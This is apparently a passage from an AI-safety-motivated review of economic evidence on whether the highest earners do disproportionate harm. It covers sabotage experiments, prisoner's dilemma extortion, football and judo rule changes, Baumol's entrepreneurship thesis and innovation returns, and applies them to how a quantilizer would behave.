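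In the contest where their reports had no effect on pay, students credited each other with about one envelope fewer than the letter carrier did. The evidence is weak (p = 0.09), but Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competition may provoke some hostility even when people can't earn more by acting on it.

Students also produced less in the contest where they could gain by undercounting each other's work. They stuffed 12.3 envelopes on average, compared with 13.7 under piece rates and 14.8 when there was a bonus but no way to gain by undercounting. Only 60% of students in that contest expected the others to count their work correctly, and those who expected to be cheated did less and worse work. So part of the harm in such a contest is lost work, which wouldn't show up in a record of sabotage.

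Undercounting happened mainly when the other person had produced more. A student four envelopes behind a rival would typically report a gap of about three. So the less productive students did more of the harm, much as theory suggests when everyone wants to hold back the leader. The concentration ratio for undercounting would probably be below 1 if we ranked the students by the letter carrier's count. It could be higher if we ranked them by earnings, because undercounting rivals improves a student's own chance of winning the 25 dollars.

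### Does competition make people worse in general?

Both of these experiments gave people an obvious way to hurt their rivals and a prize for doing it. Competition may matter much less without such an option. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design online experiments testing whether competition affects moral behavior, each with a competitive condition and a control condition. They ran 45 of the designs and randomly assigned 18,123 participants among them, about 400 per design. They had committed to reporting every result, so the pooled estimate isn't biased by the usual tendency to publish only striking findings.

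Across all the designs, competition made moral behavior worse by about 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). This effect is small: if behavior follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the control condition about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results differed between designs by more than chance can explain. Competition made behavior significantly worse in eight designs and significantly better in two, at the 5% level. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.18, or twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in just under a third of the designs. Other teams' ratings of each design's quality didn't predict the direction of its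 result.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that competition doesn't make people much worse in general, but it is weaker evidence about contests where harming a rival is an effective way to get the prize. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, but 18 others measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. Someone who gives less to charity hasn't harmed anyone in the sense used here, and stinginess may not help a person win. The results therefore don't show that sabotage contests do only a tiny amount of harm.

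The estimates compare average behavior, so they too concern the harm level. To learn about top earners, we need experiments that link each person's actions to their earnings.

### Beating a partner and earning a lot

The most useful of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) used the following payoffs in euro cents, with the row player's payoff first.

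| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

In a single round, defecting earns a player more money whatever the partner does, and it costs the partner 30 or 40 cents. But if both cooperate, they earn three times as much as if both defect, so the game is positive-sum. When the same two people play many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

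William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that this makes a kind of extortion possible. An extortionate player cooperates just often enough that the partner does best by cooperating, and keeps most of the gains. For example, the player might defect in the first round and whenever the partner has just defected, but cooperate two times in three after the partner cooperates. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner averages 37 cents a round and the partner 20. A partner who always defects would get only 10.

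A generous player cooperates in the first round, always cooperates after the partner does, and sometimes forgives a defection, say one time in ten. This player never earns more than the partner, but two generous players each earn 30 cents every round. Under these rules, the long-run average payoffs in cents per round are as follows.

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
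| Extortionate | Always cooperates | 37 | 20 |
| Extortionate | Generous | 18 | 14 |
| Extortionate | Extortionate | 10 | 10 |
| Generous | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Generous | Generous | 30 | 30 |
| Generous | Always defects | 9 | 14 |

The extortioner never earns less than the partner. But in a large population of half extortioners and half generous players, paired at random, extortioners would average 14 cents a round and generous players 22. Extortioners would fill the top half of a ranking by how often people beat their partners, but the bottom half of a ranking by money earned.

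A quantilizer would therefore behave very differently depending on whether its utility function counted wins or money. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a similar split in a tournament of 204 computer strategies. The strategies with the most wins behaved extortionately and often got stuck in mutual defection. Those with the highest total scores did not extort one another, although they did extort many of the weaker strategies.

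That last result suggests that extortion can still pay against partners who put up with it. The highest payoff in the table is the 37 cents an extortioner earns from someone who always cooperates. If an extortioner meets only generous players and people who always cooperate, extortion becomes the more profitable strategy once about 64% of partners always cooperate. The concentration ratio therefore depends heavily on how readily victims fight back.

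In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortionate opponents earned more than every person they faced, but less than the generous opponents did. Most people refused to cooperate fully with an extortionate opponent, even though this reduced their own earnings, because it reduced the opponent's by more.

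In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced, which made it harder for the partner to fight back. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved extortionately. These 13 earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 earned 22.1. The game was positive-sum, so a positive-sum payoff structure doesn't by itself prevent the more harmful players from earning the most.

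### A bonus for out-earning the partner

Becks and Milinski came close to the ideal test of payoff structure, in which only the reward changes. They put 102 biology students at the University of Kiel into pairs for 49 rounds of the game above. Fifteen pairs played only for the payoffs in the table. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win a bonus of 10 euros by earning at least 10% more than the partner over the whole game. In the remaining 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus. It was about equal to what an average player in those pairs earned from all 49 rounds.

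| | No bonus | One player can win the bonus | Either player can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices to cooperate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average earnings per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

Defection rose from 45% to 65% of choices when the researchers added a bonus for rank to a positive-sum game. People also defect to protect themselves from a partner who exploits them, so not every defection is harm in the full sense. Still, the bonus lowered both players' average earnings, not counting the bonus itself. It made little difference whether one player or both could win the bonus, perhaps because the partner of someone trying to win it soon started defecting too.

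The bonus also changed which behavior paid best. Players whose behavior looked extortionate earned less than players in the generous pairs of the group without a bonus when the bonus isn't counted, and far more when it is. (The text describes the comparison group as the generous players, while a figure caption describes it as their partners, who earned somewhat more.) The extortionate players earned more than their partners either way, but extortion was worth doing only because the experimenters paid extra for beating the partner. These players cooperated no more in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, even though their partners kept punishing them.

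Part of this result is nearly circular. Becks and Milinski looked for extortion only among players who had out-earned their partners by at least 10%, which was also the condition for winning the bonus, so these players were bound to look successful once the bonus was included. The more informative finding is that beating their partners didn't bring them high earnings in the game itself.

### Costly punishment among the top earners

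Extortioners harm others for money, but people also harm others at their own expense, out of anger or to teach them a lesson. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 students from the Boston area play a series of games with random partners, using units worth 10 cents each. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. A player could cooperate, which cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3 units depending on the session, or defect, which took 1 unit from the partner. In two of the four sessions, a player could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

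Players who used this last option, which the researchers call costly punishment, earned less than those who didn't. In the session where cooperation gave the partner 2 units, none of the five highest earners among the 30 players ever punished anyone, so the concentration ratio for punishment alone was zero in the top sixth. Punishers cooperated about as often as other players, so cooperating too much doesn't explain their lower earnings. When a partner defected, the highest earners usually defected in return instead of punishing.

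The winners still did harm, because each defection took a unit from somebody. In that session, 40% of choices were defections and 7.6% were punishments, so an average choice cost the partner about 0.40 units through defection and 0.30 through punishment. If the top five cooperated as often as everyone else and defected the rest of the time, they would have cost their partners about 0.48 units per choice, compared with an average of 0.70, which gives a concentration ratio of about 0.7. That is much less striking than "winners don't punish", but it suggests that the best-paid people did somewhat less harm than average.

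*When Punishment Pays* objects that the result follows from the two-player design. With only one partner, people can already retaliate by defecting, so they have little reason to pay to hurt that partner. In a larger group, defecting hurts everyone, so punishment is useful for singling out one offender. The objection limits how far we can generalize from punishment in pairs. The finding seems fairly solid within pairs, since Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, also found no added benefit from punishment when strong players faced weak ones.

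The two sessions without punishment are more relevant to payoff structure, although Dreber and colleagues ran them only as controls. When cooperation gave the partner 2 units, players defected 79% of the time, and those who cooperated less earned more. When it gave the partner 3 units, they defected 57% of the time, and cooperation had no clear relation to earnings. So when cooperation created more value, people did less harm on average, and the harm was no longer noticeably concentrated among top earners. This fits the guess that top payoffs involve less harm in positive-sum settings. But there was only one session of each kind, with at most 30 players in each, so the difference could easily be due to who took part.

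Whether more harmful players earn more can also depend on whether players know who their partners are. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* found that players who defected more often earned more when everyone was anonymous, but those who cooperated more often earned more when players knew their partners' identities. The typical player lost money in the anonymous condition and made money in the other.

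### Does winning make people dishonest?

Even if successful people behave worse, success may cause the bad behavior rather than result from it. This matters for a quantilizer. If people get rich by honest work and only then start to cheat, a record of rich people's conduct would contain a lot of cheating, even though the actions that made them rich were harmless. The measured concentration ratio would then be too high.

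Amos Schurr and Ilana Ritov reported in 2016 that winning makes people more dishonest. Students first competed in pairs at an image-judging task. Each then played an unrelated game with a different student. They rolled two dice under a cup, looked at the result through a hole, and took that many shekels from a packet of 12, leaving the rest for the other student. Nobody else could see the dice, so the researchers could detect lying only in the group average, which would be about 7 if everyone were honest. Winners of the earlier task claimed significantly more than 7 on average, but losers did not.

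Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, point out that the original experiments were small. Only 23 people rolled dice in the comparison group, which hadn't competed, and Schurr and Ritov had not randomly assigned people to that group or the competition. Winners and losers might also differ because losing makes people more honest, not because winning makes them less honest.

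Colman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259 students in Britain, whom they assigned at random to win, lose or do the first task without competing. To control who won, they secretly paired each competitor with an accomplice who got either a perfect score or zero. The students then rolled dice for 25 pence a spot, so honest claims should average 175 pence. Winners claimed 213 pence, losers 204 and non-competitors 203. All three groups cheated, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

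In a second study, 275 students tossed their own coins ten times at home and reported the number of heads. Each had a one-in-twenty chance of being paid 5 pounds for each head they reported. Students who had won a competition reported an average of 5.73 heads, and those who had lost reported 5.68. The most comparable group, which hadn't competed but knew that any unclaimed money would go to another person, averaged 5.88.

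These replications make a large effect of winning unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. In the dice study, winners claimed 10 pence more than non-competitors, with a margin of error of about 20 pence, so an increase of 30 pence, or a little more than one spot on the dice, is consistent with the data. The original study also differed in that participants knew the leftover money would go to someone who hadn't played the dice game, and they may have felt less guilty about taking it.

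Neither experiment can show whether dishonesty helps people win, because the researchers decided who won. Winning a pair of earbuds is a small success, so people who have been rich or powerful for decades might behave differently.

### Small stakes and ready-made harms

The workers in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment earned about 19 euros for two hours, and the players in Dreber and colleagues' experiment earned about 26 dollars, including a 15-dollar fee for turning up. It isn't clear in which direction larger stakes would change the results. A bigger prize gives people more reason to cheat, but serious cheating outside the laboratory can also end a career or lead to prison, risks that participants in these experiments don't face.

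The games are also short. Harm that pays over four rounds may not pay over twenty years, once victims have had time to warn others or go to court. Short games can also miss benefits that come after the costs. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups whose members could pay to punish each other tended to earn less than other groups in the early rounds, but their earnings rose steadily afterward.

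These experiments are also too small to examine only the very highest earners. The top sixth of 30 players is five people. Even in the large meta-analysis, each condition of each design had only about 200 participants, so the top hundredth would be two people. The payoffs are bounded too. The instructions for one of Dreber and colleagues' sessions capped earnings from the game at 25 dollars, so no one could earn a thousand times as much as the typical player. The results are therefore most relevant to a quantilizer with a fairly large *q*, such as 0.2 or 0.5.

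Finally, the experimenter decides what harm is possible and how much it pays. Students who see a box for lowering a rival's output may assume they are supposed to use it, which could make the measured level of harm too high. It could also be too low, because students can't invent a new kind of fraud or find a loophole the experimenter overlooked. If the highest payoffs in a real market come from a harmful method that only a few people discover, an experiment with a fixed set of choices won't include it.

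## What happened when the rules of reward changed

Sports officials sometimes change how they reward or punish players while the game and most of the players stay the same. This makes sport a good place to study how incentives affect behavior outside the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta (2025) points out in *The beautiful dataset* that the stakes are high, the players are experts, and researchers can see both the exact rules and what people do. Economists have closely studied two such changes. Football leagues increased the reward for winning, and judo officials removed the penalty for a first offense.

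### Three points for a win

Teams in Spain's top football (soccer) league used to get two points for a win and one for a draw. In 1995 the league raised the reward for a win to three points, as England had done in 1981, in the hope that teams would attack more.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful* (2005), Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied how teams responded to the new rule. To separate its effect from other changes, such as stricter refereeing, they also tracked the same teams in a competition whose rewards had not changed. They subtracted the change in that competition from the change in the league and attributed the difference to the rule.

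Teams attacked more, but they also committed substantially more sabotage, and scoring didn't increase. According to *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science*, in the magazine strategy+business, players committed more fouls and more of the unsporting behavior that earns a yellow card (a formal warning). Once ahead, teams used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Using extra defenders is legitimate, but the fouls are sabotage in the sense used here. Attendance also fell, and teams that sabotaged more reduced the crowds at their rivals' stadiums.

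*The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2009) counts red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match. It compares the last Spanish season under the old rule with the first under the new one.

| Position of the offending team | Red cards per match, 1994/95 | Red cards per match, 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
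| Behind | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The increase was largest among teams that were winning, because they now had more to lose. A team that let a one-goal lead slip into a draw lost two points under the new rule instead of one, so it had twice as much reason to stop the next goal by any means. For the trailing team, an equalizer was worth one point under both rules.

Whenever one team is ahead, another is behind, so teams in total spend equal time leading and trailing. Leading teams got about a third as many red cards as trailing teams before the change, and about four fifths as many after it. If we rank these teams by the score at the time, the concentration ratio for the leading half rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Leading teams still did slightly less harm than average, but the larger reward had removed most of the difference.

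After adjusting for local rivalries, home advantage and the time left to play, del Corral and colleagues found no clear change in the overall chance of a red card under the new rule. Leading teams became more likely to receive one and trailing teams less likely, and the two changes offset each other.

The study had no comparison competition, so leading teams might have been getting rougher for some other reason. The number of red cards is also small. Leading teams got about 27 in the 380 matches of the first season and about 60 in the 462 matches of the second. The statistical tests allow for similarities between matches in the same season, but this is hard to do reliably with only two seasons.

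Garicano and Palacios-Huerta instead compared 1994/95 with 1998/99, to give teams time to adjust. By then FIFA, football's international federation, had made tackling from behind a red-card offense. Del Corral and colleagues object that this comparison mixes the effects of two rule changes. But FIFA's rule should have affected the comparison competition too, so subtracting the change in that competition should remove most of the rule's effect.

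Neither study shows what happens when a positive-sum game becomes zero-sum. Under the old rule, the two teams' points from a match always totaled two, so the match was exactly zero-sum in league points. Under the new rule, they total three if a team wins and two if the teams draw. This made matches slightly less zero-sum, yet sabotage still increased. The league table is a contest for rank under both rules, but the new rule changed how much a team could gain by beating its opponent.

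### A free first penalty in judo

Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in tournaments: Evidence from a natural experiment*, studied a change in punishment that left the prize for winning unchanged. A judo fighter can win outright with a perfect throw, or on the score from less perfect throws and holds. A fighter who illegally hinders an attack, for example by bending back the opponent's fingers or refusing to engage, receives a penalty called a *shido*. Before 2009, the first shido gave the opponent a *koka*, the lowest score. The International Judo Federation then abolished the koka, so the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. The second, third and fourth shidos gave the opponent the same scores as before, and the fourth still lost the fight.

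The researchers compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shido per fighter in each fight | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Fighters with at least one | 34% | 58% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10% | 30% |
| Average time to the first shido, if any | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights decided by shido | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled, even though only the first penalty no longer had consequences. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters now took the first penalty as soon as they were in difficulty, which left more time in the fight for them to get into difficulty again. So an authority that forgives first offenses may also see more repeat offenses.

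The study had no comparison group, but penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so a continuing upward trend can't explain the jump. A more serious problem is that referees may give penalties more readily when the score isn't affected, which would raise the count even if fighters behaved exactly as before. Abolishing the koka also meant that the weakest throws no longer scored, which may have changed how fighters attacked.

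Highly ranked fighters committed slightly fewer offenses than others (a correlation of −0.04), and fighters committed more when they faced a highly ranked opponent (0.15). This resembles the envelope-stuffing experiment, where students mostly undercounted the work of people who had produced more. Strong and weak fighters did not clearly differ in how they responded to the new rule. So if we rank fighters by ability, the concentration ratio was probably a little below 1 in both years.

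A judo fight is zero-sum under either rule, with one winner and one loser, so payoff structure can't explain the increase. Even if referees account for part of it, the change in punishment seems to have had a large effect on harm. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory experiment, moving workers from a fixed wage to a contest also roughly doubled sabotage. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but there is no obvious reason to think payoff structure matters more than punishment.

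### Where ambitious people put their effort

When the rules of reward change, many ambitious people can change occupation, choosing between starting a business, seeking political office and joining a gang. Baumol (1990) argued in *Entrepreneurship* that societies always have entrepreneurs and differ most in where these people direct their effort. He used the word for anyone who finds ingenious ways to gain wealth, power or prestige, which can include both inventors and warlords. Some entrepreneurs create value, while others engage in rent-seeking (spending effort on capturing existing wealth instead of creating more) or in crime and war, which can destroy wealth.

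Baumol proposed that the rules that set the relative payoffs of different entrepreneurial activities vary dramatically between times and places, and that entrepreneurs shift their efforts as the rules change.

In ancient Rome, the rules in Baumol's sense let people of high status get rich respectably from land, moneylending and political office, but they lost standing if they took part in industry or commerce. Office paid extremely well. Cicero governed the province of Cilicia honestly, by the standards of the time, and still came away with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he considered enough for a year of luxury. Romans left much of commerce to freed slaves, and those who did well at it often retired to the countryside to live off land and loans. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC but made little use of it until the third century AD. Engineers in Alexandria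 built a working steam engine, which opened and closed the doors of a temple.

In Europe in the earlier Middle Ages, people got rich mainly by fighting. Barons tried to seize each other's land and castles, and younger sons of English nobles, who couldn't inherit the estate, often had to choose between the church and war. Innovation is not always positive-sum, because people can also use it to fight over existing wealth, as these nobles and their rivals did when they adopted the crossbow and built round stone towers that attackers couldn't bring down by digging under the corners.

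By the end of the eleventh century the rules had changed. Towns had won protection against arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the church, and later governments, were restraining private wars. Water mills spread quickly, and people used them to saw timber, pound cloth and work furnace bellows as well as grind grain. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Then the Hundred Years' War made fighting more profitable again, bands of mercenaries roamed Europe, and the industrial boom ended.

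This case is more persuasive than Rome because behavior within one region seems to have changed with the rules, first one way and then the other. But plague and perhaps a colder climate also hit Europe in the fourteenth century, and either could have ended the boom without any change in incentives.

The mills also show that one person can do both kinds of work. Cistercian monks were among the most active mill builders, and they were known for suing to stop their neighbors from using animal-powered mills. Baumol suggests that millers may have wanted the monopoly more than the greater efficiency. Some of the highest-earning medieval innovators therefore probably relied partly on coercion, even though the mills made flour cheaper to produce.

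### What the historical cases can prove

Baumol writes that the cases "hardly 'prove'" his second proposition, that he relied on historians' accounts, and that scholars dispute many of them. Rules usually change so slowly that he had to compare societies centuries apart, which also differed in technology, religion and much else. He also notes that a change in the rules may bring forward different people, so the men who built mills in 1200 may have had little in common with those who seized castles in 900.

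The evidence for the two propositions also overlaps. Historians know Roman office was lucrative partly because they know officials grew rich. The same fact is evidence about both rewards and behavior, which makes it harder to test whether one caused the other.

Most of the cases concern what entrepreneurs did in general, but one includes figures for the very rich. The historian Eric Hobsbawm estimated that in England at the end of the seventeenth century, the richest merchants earned perhaps three times as much as the richest manufacturers, while the wealthiest noble families earned more than ten times as much as rich merchants. Hobsbawm believed these families owed their position to the winning side in the Civil War. Other historians say the war redistributed little property and the elite depended on royal charters and monopolies.

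On either account, the largest incomes in the country came from force or privilege rather than from making things. This suggests that harm was concentrated among the highest payoffs in a society that rewarded taking so well. The evidence is limited, though, because the figures cover a few families and a noble who inherited an estate could live off it without personally seizing anything.

### Engineers, lawyers and lobbyists

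Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny independently reached much the same hypothesis, as Baumol acknowledges. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), they used students' choice of subject as a rough measure of where a country's talent goes. Countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grew faster, and those with a higher proportion of law students grew more slowly.

"The Allocation of Talent" treats engineering as a sign of productive work and law as a sign of rent-seeking, which is crude because lawyers also draft the contracts and defend the property that inventors rely on. Growth may also draw students into engineering, rather than result from their work. And a country can grow slowly without anyone doing more harm.

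*Testing Baumol* (Sobel, 2008) compared the quality of American states' institutions using an index of economic freedom, which runs from zero to ten and gives higher scores to states with smaller governments, lower taxes, secure property and lighter labor regulation. States with higher scores had more venture capital, more patents per person and more new businesses. States with the lowest scores had the worst records on lobbying and abusive lawsuits.

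In Sobel's model, a person divides their effort between business and politics until an extra hour pays the same in both. If the state has fewer subsidies to give away, lobbying pays less and people spend more time on business. Sobel doesn't discuss what the model implies for top payoffs, but if people had similar abilities and could switch freely, neither activity would pay better for long, and harm would be about as common among high earners as among low earners. In practice people differ, and Sobel expects some to become full-time lobbyists.

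It is hard to tell from Sobel's comparison of states whether bad institutions cause lobbying or successful lobbyists cause bad institutions. The index combines many policies, including the minimum wage, so it is unclear which of them matters. Sobel also counts lobbying and lawsuits as unproductive and patents as productive, whatever people use them for. He gives a steel firm's antitrust case as an example of an unproductive act, but such a case could break up a cartel and save buyers a good deal of money. Baumol is more careful here and says that private antitrust suits are sometimes legitimate.

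Sobel describes private trade as positive-sum, because both parties gain from a voluntary exchange, and government transfers as zero-sum before the cost of lobbying and negative-sum after it. But his description of trade leaves out everyone except the two parties. Two firms can also voluntarily agree to fix prices, which benefits both of them but makes their customers pay more.

### Payoff structure or enforcement?

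Baumol's "rules of the game" include anything that makes one activity more rewarding than another. In Rome, commerce could make a person rich, but ambitious people avoided it, mainly because they would lose esteem. In imperial China, the emperor could confiscate a rich subject's property, so people with money avoided investing it where officials could see it. In medieval Europe, rulers and the church made private war harder.

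These rules changed the net reward for each activity, counting fines, risks and reputation, but not who gained and who lost from it. A baron who captured a castle took it from another baron whether or not the king punished him, and a mill produced flour whether or not the neighbors respected its owner. Baumol's evidence therefore supports the general claim that people respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that they behave worse because their gains come at someone else's expense.

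The same problem affects most comparisons between whole fields, which tend to differ in policing as well as payoff structure. If we compare innovators in a country with good courts to traffickers in a country without them, we can't separate the effects of payoff structure and enforcement, however much data we have on the two groups.

Enforcement can also determine the payoff structure. In the model of two farmers who arm themselves, each can gain by seizing the other's grain. If the law changes and a court fully protects the harvest, each can gain only by growing more, even though nothing else has changed. So it may sometimes make little sense to ask whether enforcement or the payoff structure matters more.

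Where the two can be separated, as in judo, punishment clearly matters. But stricter rules don't always reduce recorded offenses. Del Corral and colleagues describe studies of North American ice hockey in which randomly chosen games had an extra referee. Those games had no fewer recorded fouls. The extra referees may have deterred some fouls and caught others that a single referee would have missed, so the record alone can't show how much harm they prevented. After English football made tackling from behind punishable by a red card, red cards didn't rise but yellow cards did, which suggests that players switched to milder offenses.

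### When the winners change the rules

In Baumol's account, entrepreneurs respond to the rules. *Is Productive Entrepreneurship Getting Scarcer?* (Minniti, Naudé and Stam, 2023) reviews later work in which entrepreneurs also affect the rules and the rewards. In a model by Daron Acemoglu, each additional rent-seeker lowers the return to productive work, for example because producers lose more of what they make. If the return to productive work falls faster than the return to rent-seeking, rent-seeking can sustain itself.

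In an invented example, *n* of 100 people are rent-seekers who each do the same amount of harm. A producer earns 10 − 0.08*n* and a rent-seeker earns 7 − 0.02*n*. The last column gives the concentration ratio for the top tenth of earners.

| Rent-seekers | A producer earns | A rent-seeker earns | Concentration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 60 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 1.67 |
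| 80 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1 |

With fewer than 50 rent-seekers, producing pays better, so people switch to it until everyone produces and earns 10. With more than 50, rent-seeking pays better, and people switch until everyone does it and earns 5. The same people under the same payoff formulas can reach either outcome, depending on how many start as rent-seekers. A quantilizer that learned from a population of only producers would do no harm at any *q*, and one that learned from a population of only rent-seekers would do the same harm at every *q*. A smaller *q* makes a difference only while people are still switching, when it reduces harm if rent-seekers are in the minority and increases it if they are in the majority.

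Successful people can also change the law directly. Minniti and colleagues describe how large American banks and other corporate interests gained influence over their regulators, which led to uneven deregulation, excessive risk-taking, predatory lending and eventually the 2008 financial crisis. They use the case to show how hard it can be to tell Baumol's unproductive entrepreneurs from his destructive ones. Lobbying a regulator only redistributes wealth at first, but it can end in a housing market collapse. They also cite McCaffrey (2018), who proposes merging the two categories, arguing that the distinction breaks down once we consider what else these entrepreneurs could have done with their effort.

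Breaking the rules can also benefit other people. In China, some entrepreneurs entered businesses that the state had banned or tightly restricted, and their success helped persuade the authorities to allow market reforms that benefited others. A study that measured harm by counting broken laws would therefore count these entrepreneurs' activities as harmful, even though the state later permitted them, and would leave out much of what the banks did, because by then it was legal.

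## Harm among the most successful innovators and entrepreneurs

The medieval mill builders in Baumol's account made flour cheaper, but some also went to court to stop their neighbors from using other mills. Modern innovators may also both lower prices and obstruct competition. However much good innovation does overall, a quantilizer that copied successful innovators would be less safe the more often the biggest winners had deceived customers or illegally shut out rivals.

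### How unequal the payoffs are, and how much is luck

A small number of innovations earn most of the money. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on innovations, including patents and venture-capital investments. The top tenth brought in 48% to 93% of the total returns. Companies also differ widely in patenting and market value. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) studied 1,985 publicly traded American firms. The median firm applied for one patent a year, while the average was 26. The average market value was 16 times the median.

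People themselves differ much less than this. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels note in *The fair reward problem* (2019) that running speed or exam results seldom vary by more than a factor of two or three. Yet the physicist William Shockley found in the 1950s that some scientists were up to a hundred times as productive as others. He attributed this to projects needing many different abilities whose effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of ten parts of the job will be about 58 times as productive (1.5^10). So honest work can lead to very unequal results.

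Luck can do the same. A firm's percentage growth often doesn't depend on its size, so a firm that happens to grow early gains more from the same percentage growth later. In some markets people also prefer what others already use, so a small accidental lead can decide who wins. Sornette and colleagues give Google as a counterexample, since it entered late but became the most popular search engine in under three years. They conclude that neither luck nor merit can explain everything, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

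Luck can hide a strong link between harm and success. Suppose identical firms each have an even chance of doubling in size or staying the same size every year. After ten years, about one in a thousand has doubled every time and is 32 times as large as a typical firm. Now suppose 5% of the firms cheat, which raises their chance of doubling from 50% to 60%. About a quarter of the firms that doubled every time will be cheats, so the concentration ratio among the largest firms will be about 5.

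But a cheating firm's expected growth is 110-fold, compared with 58-fold for an honest one. A quantilizer that forecast growth correctly would therefore rank every cheating firm above every honest one. With *q* = 0.05, it would cheat every time, and the ratio would be 20.

### How much of the value innovators keep

Much of the case that innovators' fortunes are harmless rests on the claim that innovators keep little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that producers capture only a tiny fraction of the social returns from technological progress. In a 2004 version, he put the share at 2.2% for the United States between 1948 and 2001.

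When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price and keep the savings, or competition can force the price down. To estimate how much of the gains innovators keep, Nordhaus compared productivity growth with prices and profits in American business outside farming. He found that nearly all the gains went to customers through lower prices. If innovators had kept most of them, profits would have risen much more when productivity grew quickly.

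He estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings from their inventions, and that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If an invention saves 100 dollars a year, its owner earns 7 dollars in the first year, 5.60 in the second, and 35 dollars in total, while the savings continue at 100 dollars a year.

This is good evidence that innovation as a whole benefits people other than innovators. But Nordhaus measured output and prices, so his estimate leaves out harm that doesn't reduce recorded output, such as addiction. If a tobacco company found a cheaper way to roll cigarettes and lowered its prices, his method would count the change as a benefit to smokers.

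The average share may also be a poor guide to the richest innovators. An innovator's profit equals the value they created multiplied by the share they kept, so the people with the highest profits will tend to have created an unusual amount of value and kept an unusually large share of it. Suppose value and share vary independently and, in percentage terms, equally widely. An innovator with 100 times the typical profit would then most likely have created ten times the typical value and kept ten times the typical share, or about 22% instead of 2.2%. Some people keep more because they have a good patent or a product that is hard to copy, and others because they bribed an official or conspired with competitors. We can't tell from Nordhaus's figure how many of the richest innovators bribed or conspired in this way.

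### Knowledge shared and customers taken

Innovators can also gain at the expense of other firms. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects that one firm's research can have on another. The second firm may learn from the research, or it may lose customers to a better product. These effects are hard to distinguish when firms use the same technology to sell the same things, but the study could separate them because many firms use similar technology without competing, and many competitors use different technology.

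Bloom and colleagues therefore measured separately how similar firms were in the technologies they patented and in the industries where they sold their products. To check that research was causing the effects, they used changes in state and federal tax breaks, which led some firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Firms gained from research by others with similar technology and lost from research by competitors. The gains were much larger, so the return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

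Lucking and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and almost three times as many firms. They estimated the yearly return on an extra dollar of accumulated research as follows:

return to the firm = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%.

The median firm had 2.345 dollars of sales for each dollar of accumulated research. Doing 1% more research raises the firm's own output by 0.015% and other firms' output by 0.231%, through what they learn. The figure 0.086 measures how much competitors' research lowers a firm's market value. Lucking and colleagues assumed that half of this loss comes from selling less and half from lower prices. Society's return is about four times the firm's, up from about three times in the same calculation on the older data.

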